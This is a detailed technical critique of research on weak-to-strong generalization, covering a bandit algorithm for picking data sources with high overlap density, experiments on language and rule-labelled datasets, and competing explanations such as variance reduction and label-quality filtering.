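Suppose a developer can buy unlabelled film reviews from a newspaper archive, a shopping site and a discussion forum, but can afford only 2,000 in total. The weak supervisor will label them. If the student learns the hard pattern from overlap points, the developer should spend most of the money on the source with the highest overlap density. The developer doesn't know which source that is, and finding out means buying some reviews from sources that may turn out to have low overlap density.

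Developers have to choose among data sources only because examples take money or effort to obtain. A developer who already had all the reviews could run the detector on every one and keep the overlap points.

### The bandit problem

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each play brings in some money and information about that machine. If the gambler sticks with the machine that did best at first, he may miss a better one that had an unlucky start, but if he keeps testing every machine, he wastes money on the poor ones. In Shin and colleagues' version, each data source is a slot machine, and its payout in a round is the share of new points that the detector classifies as overlap points.

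The paper uses a standard solution called the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule. The rule adds an allowance for uncertainty to each source's estimated density and picks the source with the highest total. The allowance shrinks as the developer samples a source in more rounds. A source can therefore rank first because its estimated density is high or because the developer has hardly sampled it yet.

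Algorithm 1 applies the rule to $K$ sources over $T$ rounds, with the same number of points in each round:

1. Sample a batch of points from every source once. Label each batch with the supervisor and run the detector on it.
2. For each source $s$, compute

$$\text{UCB}(s) = \frac{|O(s)|}{|D(s)|} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_s}}$$

where $D(s)$ is the set of points sampled from $s$ so far, $O(s)$ is the set of detected overlap points among them, and $n_s$ is the number of rounds spent on $s$.

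3. Sample a new batch from the source with the highest value, label it, run the detector on it and update the counts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all $T$ rounds are over.

The algorithm returns the whole sample and the overlap points detected within it, and the student can train on either. Overlap points have more influence on the student only because the training set contains more of them. The algorithm does not change the loss function or give these points extra weight.

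### Two sources over 25 rounds

Suppose a rich source has an overlap density of 0.9, a poor source has a density of 0.1, and the detector measures both correctly. With $T = 25$, the allowance is $2.54/\sqrt{n_s}$. The first two rounds go to one trial of each source. The table shows some of the later choices:

| Round | Earlier rounds on rich source | UCB of rich source | Earlier rounds on poor source | UCB of poor source | Choice |
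|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.437 | 1 | 2.637 | Rich |
| 5 | 3 | 2.365 | 1 | 2.637 | Poor |
| 10 | 7 | 1.859 | 2 | 1.894 | Poor |
| 19 | 15 | 1.555 | 3 | 1.565 | Poor |
| 25 | 20 | 1.467 | 4 | 1.369 | Rich |

The poor source gets four rounds, including its trial, and the rich source gets 21. The density of the whole sample is $(21 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1)/25 = 0.772$, compared with 0.5 if the developer had divided the rounds equally. With 73 points per round, the sample contains about 1,409 overlap points instead of 913.

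The rule is still very cautious because its allowance depends on the number of rounds, although each round contains many points. As a result, every UCB value in the table exceeds 1, the highest possible density. If the detector is reliable, a single batch of 73 points usually estimates the density of either source to within about 0.07, so the developer could tell the two apart after the trial rounds. With an allowance based on the number of points, the rule would never return to the poor source, and the sample's density would be 0.868.

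However, there is a good reason to count rounds: the detector sets its two thresholds separately for each batch, so one badly placed threshold can misclassify many points at once. This makes 73 points from one batch much weaker evidence than 73 independent observations.

This caution matters more when the sources are similar. If their overlap densities were 0.4 and 0.3, the rule would give 14 rounds to the better source and 11 to the other. The sample's density would be 0.356, barely above the 0.35 that equal sampling would give.

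### What Theorem 4.3 guarantees

Shin and colleagues prove a limit on the algorithm's regret, the difference between the density of the best source, $o^*$, and the density of the sample collected by round $t$, $\bar{o}_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[o^* - \bar{o}_t] \le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{K\log T}{t}}\right)$$

The $O$ means that the formula omits a constant factor. The proof has three steps:

1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that, with probability at least $1 - 2/T^2$, every source's estimated density stays within its allowance of the true density throughout the run.
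2. As long as this holds, the best source's UCB is at least $o^*$. Any source that the rule chooses has an equal or higher UCB, so its true density can fall short of $o^*$ by at most twice its allowance.
3. Adding up these shortfalls over all rounds and dividing by $t$ gives the limit.

The theorem shows that the regret shrinks towards zero over a long enough run, but more slowly when there are more sources. It gives little information about short runs. The printed proof drops a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which does not affect the rate. With that factor restored, the upper bound on the regret is about $2\sqrt{2K\log T/t}$, or 1.44 for two sources and 25 rounds. Two densities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.44 is uninformative. The actual regret in the example is only 0.128. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 with two sources would take about 15,400 rounds.

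The proof also assumes that the detector's estimates are correct on average. Suppose shared topics lead the detector to measure a density of 0.6 for the shopping site when the true density is 0.3. If the forum's true and measured densities are both 0.5, the rule will eventually select the shopping site more often, and more rounds will only strengthen that tendency. The theorem therefore guarantees a sample with a high density only as measured by the detector.

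### A test with five artificial sources

To test the UCB rule under controlled conditions, Shin and colleagues created five sources from their synthetic data, with overlap densities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.8. Half of the remaining points in each source were easy-only and half were hard-only. Over 50 rounds of 100 points each, they compared it with random sampling and with an oracle that always sampled from the best source.

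The rule chose the best source more and more often, and the student trained on the data it selected generalized better than the one trained on randomly sampled data. If random sampling uses each source equally often, it produces a density of 0.26, while the oracle's density is 0.8. With accurate estimates, the UCB formula gives 27 rounds to the best source and 23 to the other four, for a density of about 0.49. That is much better than random sampling but less than halfway from there to the oracle. Trying each source once and then staying with the apparent best would have reached about 0.75, because the best source has a much higher density than the others.

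Like the earlier synthetic experiments, this test seems to assume perfect detection. It shows how the bandit rule behaves with reliable counts, but not how well it performs when the detector makes mistakes.

### Tests on 19 language datasets

Shin and colleagues then tested the rule on 19 text datasets with the same two language models as in their other experiments. They ran the detector on each dataset and used the results to split it into two sources, one with an overlap density of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. They compared 25 rounds of the UCB rule with 25 rounds of random sampling and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. Each round contained 12 to 98 points, depending on the dataset.

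The main text presents two datasets on which the rule improved accuracy, Amazon Polarity (product reviews) and DREAM (dialogue comprehension). In his blog post, Shin says that the strategy "consistently identifies" sources with higher overlap density on datasets such as these, but according to the paper, the rule will not help if a dataset has very few overlap points or if the detector is very noisy. An appendix plots the results for all 19 datasets but has no table of final accuracies or count of how many datasets improved.

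Each plot covers both methods over all the rounds, so the gain on a dataset can be no larger than the range of accuracies in its plot. When the student trained on the whole sample, this range was 1.4 percentage points for Amazon Polarity and 5 points for DREAM. It was below 2 points on seven of the 19 datasets and below 6 points on all of them. Part of each range also comes from the student having more data in later rounds under both methods. On five datasets, accuracy never reached 55%, which is only slightly better than guessing between two equally common labels.

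A large gain in density may bring only a small gain in accuracy. In Oh and colleagues' formula for $Q$, raising the density from 0.5 to 0.772 has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by 2.4. But on Amazon Polarity, the student was already more than 90% accurate, so even a much better training set could add fewer than 10 percentage points.

Filtering the sample also helped on this dataset. Students trained only on the detected overlap points scored between about 91.6% and 92.8%, while those trained on the whole sample stayed below 91.6%. Choosing sources at random and keeping only the overlap points worked better than using the UCB rule and keeping everything. A developer who has already paid for a sample can apply this filter at almost no extra cost. The benefit was not as clear on every dataset. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, accuracies with overlap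 points alone reached lower values than those with the full sample.

### Sources built by the detector

The language-model test is partly circular. Shin and colleagues used the detector to build a source full of detected overlap points, and the algorithm then used the same detector to look for that source. Even if the detector had selected reviews by topic instead of by pattern, the algorithm could still have found the "rich" source. The test therefore shows that the bandit rule can recover a difference the detector created, but not that the detector would correctly rank sources it wasn't used to build.

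Equal sampling from the two sources should give an estimated overlap density of 0.5, and the UCB rule should give about 0.77. On nine of the 19 datasets, however, the estimates for both methods stayed below 0.5, and on HellaSwag they never reached 0.36. This is probably because the algorithm reruns the detector on each small batch. The detector tends to split a batch into three groups even when nearly all its points are overlap points, which lowers the estimate for the rich source. The same tendency can raise the estimate for the poor source. The two sources then look more alike than they are, so the rule divides its rounds between them more evenly.

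Some sources may also have been too small. In PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, the detector found about 663 overlap points. At a density of 0.9, that is enough for a source of at most 737 points, which would last for only 14 full rounds of 51 points, while the two-source example would need 21 rounds. Unless the researchers sampled some points more than once, the rule could not have used the rich source as often as its formula required. Theorem 4.3 does not cover this problem because it assumes that no source runs out.

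The accuracy results avoid the circularity because Shin and colleagues measured accuracy against true labels. Where accuracy rose, the rich source was better for training. But the sources differed in more than overlap density. In DREAM, the detector had classified about three quarters of the points outside the overlap group as hard-only because the supervisor had low confidence in them. If the split kept that proportion, such points made up about 67% of the poor source and 7% of the rich one. The rich source would then have had much more reliable labels, and a simpler rule that preferred sources with high average confidence might have made the same choices. On real data, Shin and colleagues compared their rule only with random sampling, so the experiment does not show whether overlap density or label reliability explains the gains.

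Natural sources may also differ in the variety of their overlap points, which density does not measure. Algorithm 1 would favour a forum with many similar overlap points over a newspaper archive with fewer but more varied ones, even if the student would learn more from the archive. *The Overlap Paradigm*, a LessWrong post about a course project, raises a related concern and suggests extending the detector to look for "diverse overlap", in which hard patterns occur alongside many different easy ones. The project's toolkit implements both of Shin and colleagues' algorithms, but the post reports no new tests of source selection.

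Shin and colleagues did not test the algorithm on naturally separate sources, such as reviews from different websites. Such a test would show whether these sources differ enough in density for the algorithm to find the best one within a realistic budget. The example with densities of 0.4 and 0.3 suggests that 25 rounds may be too few to find the best source when the differences are modest. On their conference poster, they list generating synthetic data as a future direction. This could let developers create overlap points instead of searching for sources that contain them.

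## Experiments on language models and rule-labelled datasets

Looking for sources with a high overlap density makes sense only if students learn more from overlap points than from other examples. Shin and colleagues tested this on 28 real datasets. The weak labels came from a small language model for 19 datasets and from hand-written rules for the other nine. For each dataset, they built training sets with different shares of detected overlap points and compared the students' accuracy.

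### The two supervisors and their students

For the language-model experiments, Shin and colleagues took up to 10,000 training examples from each dataset and split them in half. The weak model, Qwen1.5, learned the task from the true labels of one half and labelled the other. The student, a linear probe on Llama 3, learned from those weak labels. Shin and colleagues measured the student's accuracy on up to 5,000 separate test examples with true labels. Some datasets were much smaller. QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, had only 833 examples for the student.

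All 19 datasets come from EleutherAI's collection, but EleutherAI mainly used students fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. EleutherAI also trained logistic-regression probes on activations from Llama 3's middle layer, using the same weak labels. These probes did badly on many datasets and only occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. The overlap experiments use a probe as the student, so it probably performs worse than the same model would if fine-tuned.

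The other nine datasets come from WRENCH, a benchmark whose datasets include labelling rules. They cover film and restaurant reviews, spam, census records, medical text and video. Snorkel supplied the weak labels, and a four-layer neural network learned from them. The number of examples for the student ranges from 793 (YouTube comments) to 32,065 (Commercial, which involves recognizing advertisements in television footage).

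### Changing the share at a fixed size

If Shin and colleagues had simply added overlap points, any improvement might have come from the extra data. They avoided this problem as follows:

1. They ran the detector on the weakly labelled half of a dataset. This gave an overlap group and a non-overlap group, which contained the detected easy-only and hard-only points.
2. They fixed the size of the training set. In the appendix, this size matches the smaller of the two groups, which is the largest size that allows every share from 0% to 100%.
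3. They drew training sets of that size with different shares of overlap points.
4. They trained a student on each one.

In Amazon Polarity, the detector classified an average of 3,850 of the 5,000 examples as overlap points over 20 runs. That left 1,150 other examples, so each training set had about that many. In PAWS, the detector found only 663 overlap points among 5,000 examples, so each training set had 663 examples.

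The appendix also plots a student trained on the full set of weak labels, a baseline missing from the main text's plots. Comparing against it shows whether selection makes up for the discarded data. On PAWS, for example, the baseline student trains on more than seven times as many examples as the student trained only on overlap points.

The comparison with the full set is less direct when most points are overlap points. At a share of 100%, the Amazon Polarity student trained on only 1,150 of the 3,850 available overlap points. Even if it did worse than the student trained on all 5,000 examples, a student trained on all 3,850 overlap points might not. Five other language datasets have the same problem. On the remaining 13, a share of 100% uses essentially every overlap point that the detector found, so the comparison is the one a developer would want.

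A random sample has about the same share of overlap points as the whole dataset, which is 77% for Amazon Polarity and 13% for PAWS. The student's accuracy at that point on each curve is therefore what a random training set of the same size would give. The practical benefit of overlap selection over random selection is the difference between this accuracy and the accuracy at 100%. The difference between 0% and 100% is a better test of the mechanism, but it overstates the practical benefit because nobody would deliberately remove every overlap point.

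*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random selection with several methods that choose fine-tuning examples by difficulty, using Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Random subsets did as well or better, apparently because they covered more of the original data. Overlap selection could also cover less of the data than random selection, since it favours examples that resemble those on which the supervisor had low confidence.

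### Low, medium and high overlap

Shin and colleagues expected to find three regimes:

- **Low overlap.** The student does worse than its supervisor because there are too few overlap points or the detector makes too many mistakes.
- **Medium overlap.** The student matches its supervisor or does slightly better.
- **High overlap.** The student comes close to the strong ceiling.

They illustrate each regime with one dataset from each setting. The shares in this table follow from the average counts in their appendix:

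| Regime | Dataset | Weak labels from | Examples available | Detected overlap share | Size of each training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | QuaRTz | Language model | 833 | 42% | 347 |
| Low | CDR | Rules | 4,215 | 26% | 1,108 |
| Medium | DREAM | Language model | 2,541 | 59% | 1,037 |
| Medium | IMDb | Rules | 10,000 | 45% | 2,469 |
| High | Amazon Polarity | Language model | 5,000 | 77% | 1,150 |
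| High | Commercial | Rules | 32,065 | 72% | 8,988 |

Shin and colleagues report that the student's improvement over its supervisor "in general" followed the overlap share. In the rule-based setting, they say that the student overtook the label model in "many tasks" as the share increased. They plot the results for all 28 datasets but do not tabulate the accuracies. They also do not count the datasets on which accuracy rose, stayed flat or fell, or those on which training on overlap points alone beat training on the full set. They classify QuaRTz and CDR as failures, so the effect is not universal.

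Shin and colleagues scaled the plots to fit the supervisor, the students and the strong ceiling, so the scales show how much room for improvement there was. On Amazon Polarity, every accuracy lies between about 83% and 95%. Even the worst student was fairly accurate, and overlap density could change accuracy by at most about 12 points.

Accuracy was low on three language datasets. It stayed below 60% on ANLI R2, which tests whether one text follows from another, and on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. On Anthropic HH, which consists of people's preferences between chatbot replies, all accuracies were between 49.5% and 52.5%. Even the strong ceiling, the accuracy of a probe trained on true labels, was barely better than guessing there. These datasets therefore provide almost no evidence about weak-to-strong generalization, whatever their overlap density.

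The regimes are also easier to use for explaining results after the fact than for predicting them. A student that fails despite many detected overlap points could be placed in the low regime, because the definition includes noisy detection. To use the regimes for prediction, Shin and colleagues would have had to set cut-offs for overlap density and detection error in advance, then check whether new datasets fell into the expected regime.

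### Comparing one dataset with another

Shin and colleagues say on their conference poster that the extent of overlap is "predictive of" weak-to-strong generalization. Their experiments mainly test this within a dataset, by changing the share of overlapping examples and measuring the student again. A developer might also want to use density to predict which of several datasets will produce the largest gain, but the poster and paper give no correlation between density and gain across datasets.

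In the six datasets above, higher density goes with a better regime within each setting. But the size of the training set increases in the same order, from 347 to 1,037 to 1,150 examples for the language datasets and from 1,108 to 2,469 to 8,988 for the rule-labelled ones. The better regimes could therefore be due to higher density, more data or both. The datasets also differ in topic, supervisor accuracy and strong ceiling.

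QuaRTz and IMDb have similar densities, at 42% and 45%, but illustrate different regimes. QuaRTz had 347 detected overlap points, while IMDb had an average of 4,485. This difference is equally consistent with the theory's claim that the number of overlap points determines how well the student learns the hard pattern and with the simpler claim that a student with 347 examples learns less than one with 2,469.

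EleutherAI's results are harder to reconcile with density as a predictor. Its fine-tuned students improved on their supervisors on all 21 informative datasets, including the 19 that Shin and colleagues used. The detected densities of those 19 range from 13% to 77%, so a low density did not prevent a gain. The students improved even on QuaRTz, the example of failure in the overlap experiments. EleutherAI trained on the full set of weak labels and scored its models by how well they ranked positive examples above negative ones, rather than by accuracy. Even so, the contrast suggests that whether QuaRTz falls in the low regime depends on the student and the training set as well as on the data's patterns.

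The density estimate is unstable on some datasets. Over 20 runs on IMDb, the number of detected overlap points had a standard deviation of 2,621, more than half its average. The number of hard-only points varied even more. One likely reason is that a small set of rules allows few combinations of votes, so many reviews get exactly the same confidence. A small shift in the threshold can then move thousands of reviews from one group to another. The counts were much steadier with the language-model supervisor, which gives each text its own confidence. On PAWS, for instance, the standard deviation was 43.

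### Cleaner labels as a rival explanation

When Shin and colleagues raised the share of overlap points, they also removed points on which the supervisor had low confidence. As in the source-selection test, accuracy might therefore rise because the labels contain fewer errors, even if training on overlap points has no special benefit.

How strong this effect is depends on what the overlap points replace:

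| Dataset | Overlap | Easy-only | Hard-only | Hard-only share of the non-overlap group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR | 1,108 | 191 | 2,916 | 94% |
| Anthropic HH | 1,976 | 296 | 2,729 | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 1,545 | 499 | 2,957 | 86% |
| PAWS | 663 | 1,808 | 2,529 | 58% |
| ANLI R2 | 1,404 | 1,734 | 1,863 | 52% |
| Amazon Polarity | 3,850 | 744 | 407 | 35% |
| Tennis | 2,723 | 680 | 77 | 10% |

Hard-only points make up more than half of the non-overlap group in 15 of the 19 language datasets, and at least three quarters of it in eight of the nine rule-labelled datasets. In HellaSwag, a training set with no overlap points consists mostly of examples on which the supervisor had low confidence. If the supervisor guessed on these low-confidence examples and got half of them right, and was right on 70% of the others, its labels would be 53% accurate at an overlap share of 0%, 61% at 50% and 70%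 at 100%, so almost any student would do better at the higher shares.

Shin and colleagues had true labels for all 28 datasets, so they could have measured the accuracy of the weak labels at each share, but they do not report it.

Hard-only points make poor training data under both this explanation and the overlap account, but the two differ on easy-only points. If clean labels are all that matters, a student should learn as much from correctly labelled easy-only points as from overlap points, whereas easy-only points should be much less useful if the overlap account is right.

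Other studies show that selecting confident labels can be enough to produce a gain. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) used a vision-language model to label medical images and kept only the roughly 51% on which it was most confident, which raised the weak labels' accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. Filtering slightly improved the student when it also had 50 or more true labels, but made it slightly worse when it had 20 or fewer, because losing half the images outweighed the benefit of cleaner labels.

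The overlap experiments kept the size of the training set fixed, so their students did not have less data to learn from. Earlier failures of filtering therefore do not rule out the rival explanation. EleutherAI's filter, for example, removed training data as well as wrong labels.

*Trust Functions* did compare training sets of equal size. On multiple-choice questions, choosing the weak labels on which the supervisor was most confident, rather than choosing at random, changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points for each of the eight students. On chess puzzles, the same rule helped seven of eight students, by 0.9 to 9.9 points. Cleaner labels could therefore account for a sizeable improvement on some tasks and almost none on others. The effect in the overlap experiments may be larger, because a training set with no overlap points usually has worse labels than a random one.

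### A control that would separate the two explanations

The most direct control would compare a training set of overlap points with an equally large set of easy-only points. Researchers would match the two sets on weak-label accuracy, which they could check against the true labels, and on class balance and the supervisor's confidence. If the student trained on overlap points still did better, more accurate labels could not be the reason.

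Existing data would be enough for this on some datasets. PAWS has 663 detected overlap points and 1,808 easy-only points. ANLI R2 has 1,404 and 1,734, but its low ceiling makes it a poor choice. HellaSwag has only 499 easy-only points, so both training sets would have to be small.

In a similar comparison in the synthetic experiments, adding easy-only points did not help the student on hard-only test points. On real data, the Tennis results come closest to this comparison. On average, 680 of the 757 points in the dataset's non-overlap group were easy-only, so raising the overlap share mostly replaced easy-only points. But the number of easy-only points had a standard deviation of 706, larger than the average. The make-up of the training sets must have varied greatly between runs, which makes Tennis a poor substitute for a planned control.

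The overlap account predicts that most of the student's gain comes from test examples without the easy pattern. Researchers could also test this by dividing the test set by the supervisor's confidence and measuring the gain in each part. Shin and colleagues did this kind of breakdown only on synthetic data. This test would be less decisive than the one with matched training sets, since cleaner labels might also help most on difficult examples.

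Replacing the weak labels with true ones would not distinguish the overlap account from the label-quality explanation, because under both, overlap points would lose most of their advantage. Under the overlap account, this would happen because hard-only points with true labels would also teach the student the hard pattern.

The paper, Shin's blog post and the poster do not include the comparison with matched easy-only points. *Trust Functions* makes the most similar comparison, but for a different selection rule. Its selected chess puzzles were easier than average, so the gain could have come from better labels or from easier puzzles. To separate the two, the study drew another set of puzzles with the same mix of difficulty but with labels about as accurate as those in a random sample. Easier puzzles accounted for most of the gain for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, about a third for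 one with 4 billion, and none for students with 8 and 14 billion. The results of a similar test of overlap selection might also vary by student.

No independent replication of the overlap experiments appears to exist.

### Decision trees and borrowed overlap points

To test whether the overlap effect depends on neural network activations, Shin and colleagues repeated the WRENCH experiments with XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost has no layers of activations, so the detector compared raw inputs instead. Accuracy still improved with the overlap share, though the results were noisier, which the researchers attribute to less accurate detection. The effect therefore does not seem to require a neural network.

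In a second experiment, they tested whether overlap points found with one model are useful for training another. They trained a four-layer network on the weak labels, used it to find the overlap points, and then trained XGBoost on sets with different shares of those points. They report a trend similar to that in the main experiments and take this as support for their hypothesis that overlap is a property of the data rather than the model.

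This is weaker support than it may seem. Wrong labels would harm XGBoost as well as a neural network, so the selected points should also be useful to both under the rival explanation. A more direct test would measure how far the two lists of overlap points agree, but Shin and colleagues report no such comparison.

The choice of model seems to have mattered, judging by the scales of the plots. On Commercial, XGBoost's accuracies were all above 86% when the detector used raw inputs, but the plot's scale extends down to 60% when the detector used the network. On Tennis, the lower end of the scale drops from above 75% to 40% or less. The supervisor, the strong ceiling and the student trained on the full set should be the same in both experiments, so the difference probably comes from the students trained on selected points. The network must have divided the data differently, or into groups of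 different sizes, and some of the resulting training sets were much worse.

Both experiments also used the same supervisor, Snorkel. Because overlap points depend on what the supervisor can use, they should not transfer between supervisors of very different ability, even if they transfer between students. Researchers could easily test this on the language datasets by replacing Qwen1.5 with a larger model and seeing how the detected groups changed.

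Shin and colleagues also did not test transfer between tasks, since they evaluated every student on the dataset that supplied its training examples. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by contrast, trained a classifier only on ARC, a set of science exam questions, to predict whether the strong model already knows the answer to a question. The classifier's predictions carried over to some degree to five other datasets, including reading comprehension and mathematics. Algorithm 2 avoids part of the transfer problem by setting new thresholds for each dataset, but a student might still learn a hard pattern from one task's overlap points that is useless on another task.

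### Tasks and models still to test

All the real-data experiments involve classification, where the student chooses a label. In text generation, the supervisor writes a whole answer, whose parts may depend on different patterns. A mathematical solution might begin with an easy step and end with one the supervisor cannot do. It is unclear whether such a solution should count as an overlap point, or what confidence score it should get. Shin and colleagues list generative tasks such as reasoning as future work on their poster.

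Reward modelling is also effectively untested. Anthropic HH is the nearest example, but the probe scores 52% on it with true labels, so the result cannot show whether better data selection would help. A fine-tuned student might score higher with true labels. Burns and colleagues found small gains on OpenAI's reward data, which suggests that an improvement would be valuable.

Full fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken the effect of overlap density. It lets the student adjust its activations, so the student might learn hard patterns that a probe cannot. It also gives the student more capacity to copy its supervisor's mistakes, especially on the hard-only points that remain in the training set.

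The experiments used only one pair of models, both from 2024. The densities measured here would not apply to a newer supervisor. Repeating the experiments with several pairs would show whether the effect holds as the gap between supervisor and student grows, which is the situation weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for.

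## The overlap explanation against other accounts and selection rules

A student can outperform its supervisor without learning any pattern that the supervisor lacks. Because the supervisor learned from a limited sample of true labels, part of its error is variance, meaning that a different sample would have led to different mistakes. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Discrepancies are Virtue* that a student can average out much of this variance. Their account does not mention overlap points, so weak-to-strong gains may not need them.

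### Averaging out the supervisor's chance errors

Dong and colleagues (ICML 2025) give the example of two models that identify a car's brand from a photograph. The supervisor relies on the car's design and the student on its logo, and either is enough to do the task well. A supervisor trained on few labelled photos will misidentify some designs, but its mistakes are almost unrelated to the logos. For the student, they therefore act like random errors and average out over many photos.

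To make this precise, the paper treats both models as linear regressions on features from pretraining. The supervisor uses $d_w$ independent feature directions and the student uses $d_s$. A third number, $d_{s\wedge w}$, measures how many directions they share, counting partly aligned directions as fractions. The supervisor trains on $n$ true labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the student trains on $N$ weak labels. If the features are Gaussian, the supervisor's variance is

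$$V_w = \frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{n-d_w-1}$$

Let $a = d_{s\wedge w}/d_w$ be the fraction of the supervisor's directions that the student shares. The student's variance is then

$$V_s = V_w\left(a + (1-a)\,\frac{d_s}{N}\right)$$

The supervisor's chance error is spread over its $d_w$ directions. The student reproduces the part in the directions the two models share, no matter how many weak labels it gets. The rest is multiplied by $d_s/N$, so it shrinks as the number of weak labels, $N$, grows.

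In the paper's simulations, $d_w$ is 200 and $d_s$ is 100. The table shows the student's variance as a share of the supervisor's, calculated from the formula:

| Shared directions | 1,000 weak labels | 5,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 46.1% |

In the variance account, the student gains more when it shares fewer features with the weak model. This does not conflict with the overlap account, which is about two patterns in the same example, but the two accounts lead to different ways of selecting data. In the variance account, the number of weak labels matters, and the formula gives no reason to prefer some examples to others. With 10 shared directions, cutting the training set from 5,000 examples to 1,000 doubles the student's variance.

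Dong and colleagues tested the theory on age estimation from face photographs, with one student and five supervisors from the ResNet family of image networks. The student shared about 87% of the feature directions of the two smallest supervisors and about 58% of those of the other three. It tended to recover more of the performance gap when the shared fraction was lower. The larger supervisors also used more directions in total, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of the shared fraction. A test on coloured handwritten digits avoided this problem, because all four supervisors used between 117 and 128 directions. The student again did better with the supervisors it shared fewer directions with.

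The researchers also added noise to the training labels. PGR rose with the noise on the faces, the digits and a set of film-review phrases, as expected if the student removes variance. This shows that averaging can produce a gain, but not how much of the gain on ordinary data comes from averaging, because the added noise increases the kind of error that averaging removes. In a simulation with very little label noise, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

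### What would tell the two accounts apart

Each car photo shows both a design and a logo, so each one resembles an overlap point. The accounts differ in what they assume about the supervisor. In the car example, training the supervisor on more labelled photos would make it nearly perfect and leave the student little to correct. In the overlap account, the supervisor cannot use the hard pattern, so it would still guess on hard-only points however much it was trained.

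Researchers could test for this difference by training 20 supervisors on different samples of true labels, averaging their predictions and using the result as weak labels. Averaging would remove most of the variance. If a student still outperformed the averaged supervisor by a wide margin, variance could not be the main reason for the gain. If the margin almost disappeared, overlap points would not be needed to explain the original gain.

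Variance reduction cannot explain the large gain on hard-only points in Shin and colleagues' synthetic experiments, because the supervisor's input did not include the hard features.

On real data, a breakdown of the gain by the supervisor's confidence would be harder to interpret. The supervisor's low-confidence answers are also the ones most likely to change if it is trained on a different sample, so a gain concentrated on those examples would fit both accounts.

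Both mechanisms may operate at once. Dong and colleagues limit their theory to tasks that both models can represent well, and expect the mechanism to change when this condition fails. Variance reduction might explain why EleutherAI's students improved even on PAWS, where the detector classified only 13% of examples as overlap points. Overlap points would then matter most where the supervisor lacks a pattern.

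### Selecting labels that are likely to be right

A selection rule that ignores hard patterns poses another challenge. *Trust Functions*, presented at ICML 2026, describes a small neural network that uses the supervisor's last-layer activations to predict whether a weak label is correct. After training on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with known answers, the network scored the supervisor's answers on five other multiple-choice datasets, and the rule kept the highest-scoring answers.

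In one comparison, the supervisor was OLMo2-1B, with about a billion parameters, and the student had 13 billion. Every rule selected the same number of examples, up to 2,000 per dataset. The table shows the student's accuracy:

| Training data for the student | All five datasets | OpenBookQA | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 65.4% | 75.9% |
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 54.2% | 79.8% |
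| Weak labels with the highest confidence | 75.1% | 55.4% | 80.0% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.5% |

Training on weak labels selected by trust score came within 0.3 points of training on true labels, a small but statistically significant difference. About four fifths of the method's average advantage over random selection comes from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions for which most weak labels were wrong. The supervisor answered only a third of its test questions correctly, and training on randomly selected weak labels left the student much worse than before. Essentially all the labels that the trust function selected there were correct.

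The trust function favoured easy examples in mathematics, as it did in chess. With a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor, the easiest of five difficulty levels made up 12% of the available problems but 57% of the selected ones. The two hardest levels went from 67% of the available problems to 12% of those selected.

These results challenge the claim that easy-only points add little. The trust function selects only for correct labels and tends to pick easy examples, yet students trained on its selections did almost as well as students trained on true labels, and on chess some did better. If most of the selected examples were easy-only, the students did not need many overlap points.

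But an example that is easy to label can be an overlap point rather than an easy-only point, like the review that begins "Incredible" and goes on to mention a second ticket. The selected sets may contain many such examples. Nobody has measured how many, but researchers could estimate the number by running Algorithm 2 on the same questions. The multiple-choice results are also weak evidence about easy examples, because the study did not measure the difficulty of those questions.

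The student's prior knowledge also matters. The student answered 73.8% of the questions correctly before any training on these tasks, so it could already use many of the relevant patterns. Easy examples with correct labels may have been enough to draw out that knowledge. A student that had to learn a new hard pattern from the training data might depend more on overlap points.

The trust function also needs labelled data. MMLU provided about 100,000 examples. In a chess test, 1,000 labelled puzzles were enough for a usable but less accurate version. The data must come from a similar kind of task, since a trust function trained on chess was barely better than chance at judging answers to multiple-choice questions. For those datasets, the researchers also used true labels to decide how many examples to select, though not which ones.

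Algorithm 2 needs no such data. Developers could set aside some of the supervisor's true labels for a trust function, but they could not safely reuse the examples the supervisor trained on, because the supervisor is likely to be unusually accurate on them. That would make its answers look more trustworthy than they are.

Better confidence scores might narrow the gap between the methods. When the researchers put five solved examples in the supervisor's prompt before measuring its confidence, the 13-billion-parameter student reached 77.9% instead of 75.1%. Algorithm 2 starts by separating examples by confidence, so the same change might also improve overlap detection.

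### When the easy pattern is misleading

The overlap account assumes that the easy pattern reliably predicts the label. But a supervisor may learn a spurious pattern, one that goes with the label in most examples without being the reason for it. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass and camels in deserts, so a supervisor that relies on the background will confidently label a cow on sand as a camel.

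Suppose such a supervisor labels 1,000 photos using only the background. If 5% of the photos have an unusual background, the weak labels match the animal, which is the hard pattern here, in 950 photos. That gives the student good evidence about what cows and camels look like. If half the photos have an unusual background, 500 labels are right and 500 are wrong, so the evidence cancels out. Every photo contains both patterns in both cases, so overlap density would not reveal the problem.

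Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a less extreme case where both models can represent the task well but the supervisor has limited data. They call the photos with unusual backgrounds the minority group. Its share is $\eta_\ell$ in the supervisor's labelled data, $\eta_u$ in the student's training data and $\eta_t$ in the test data.

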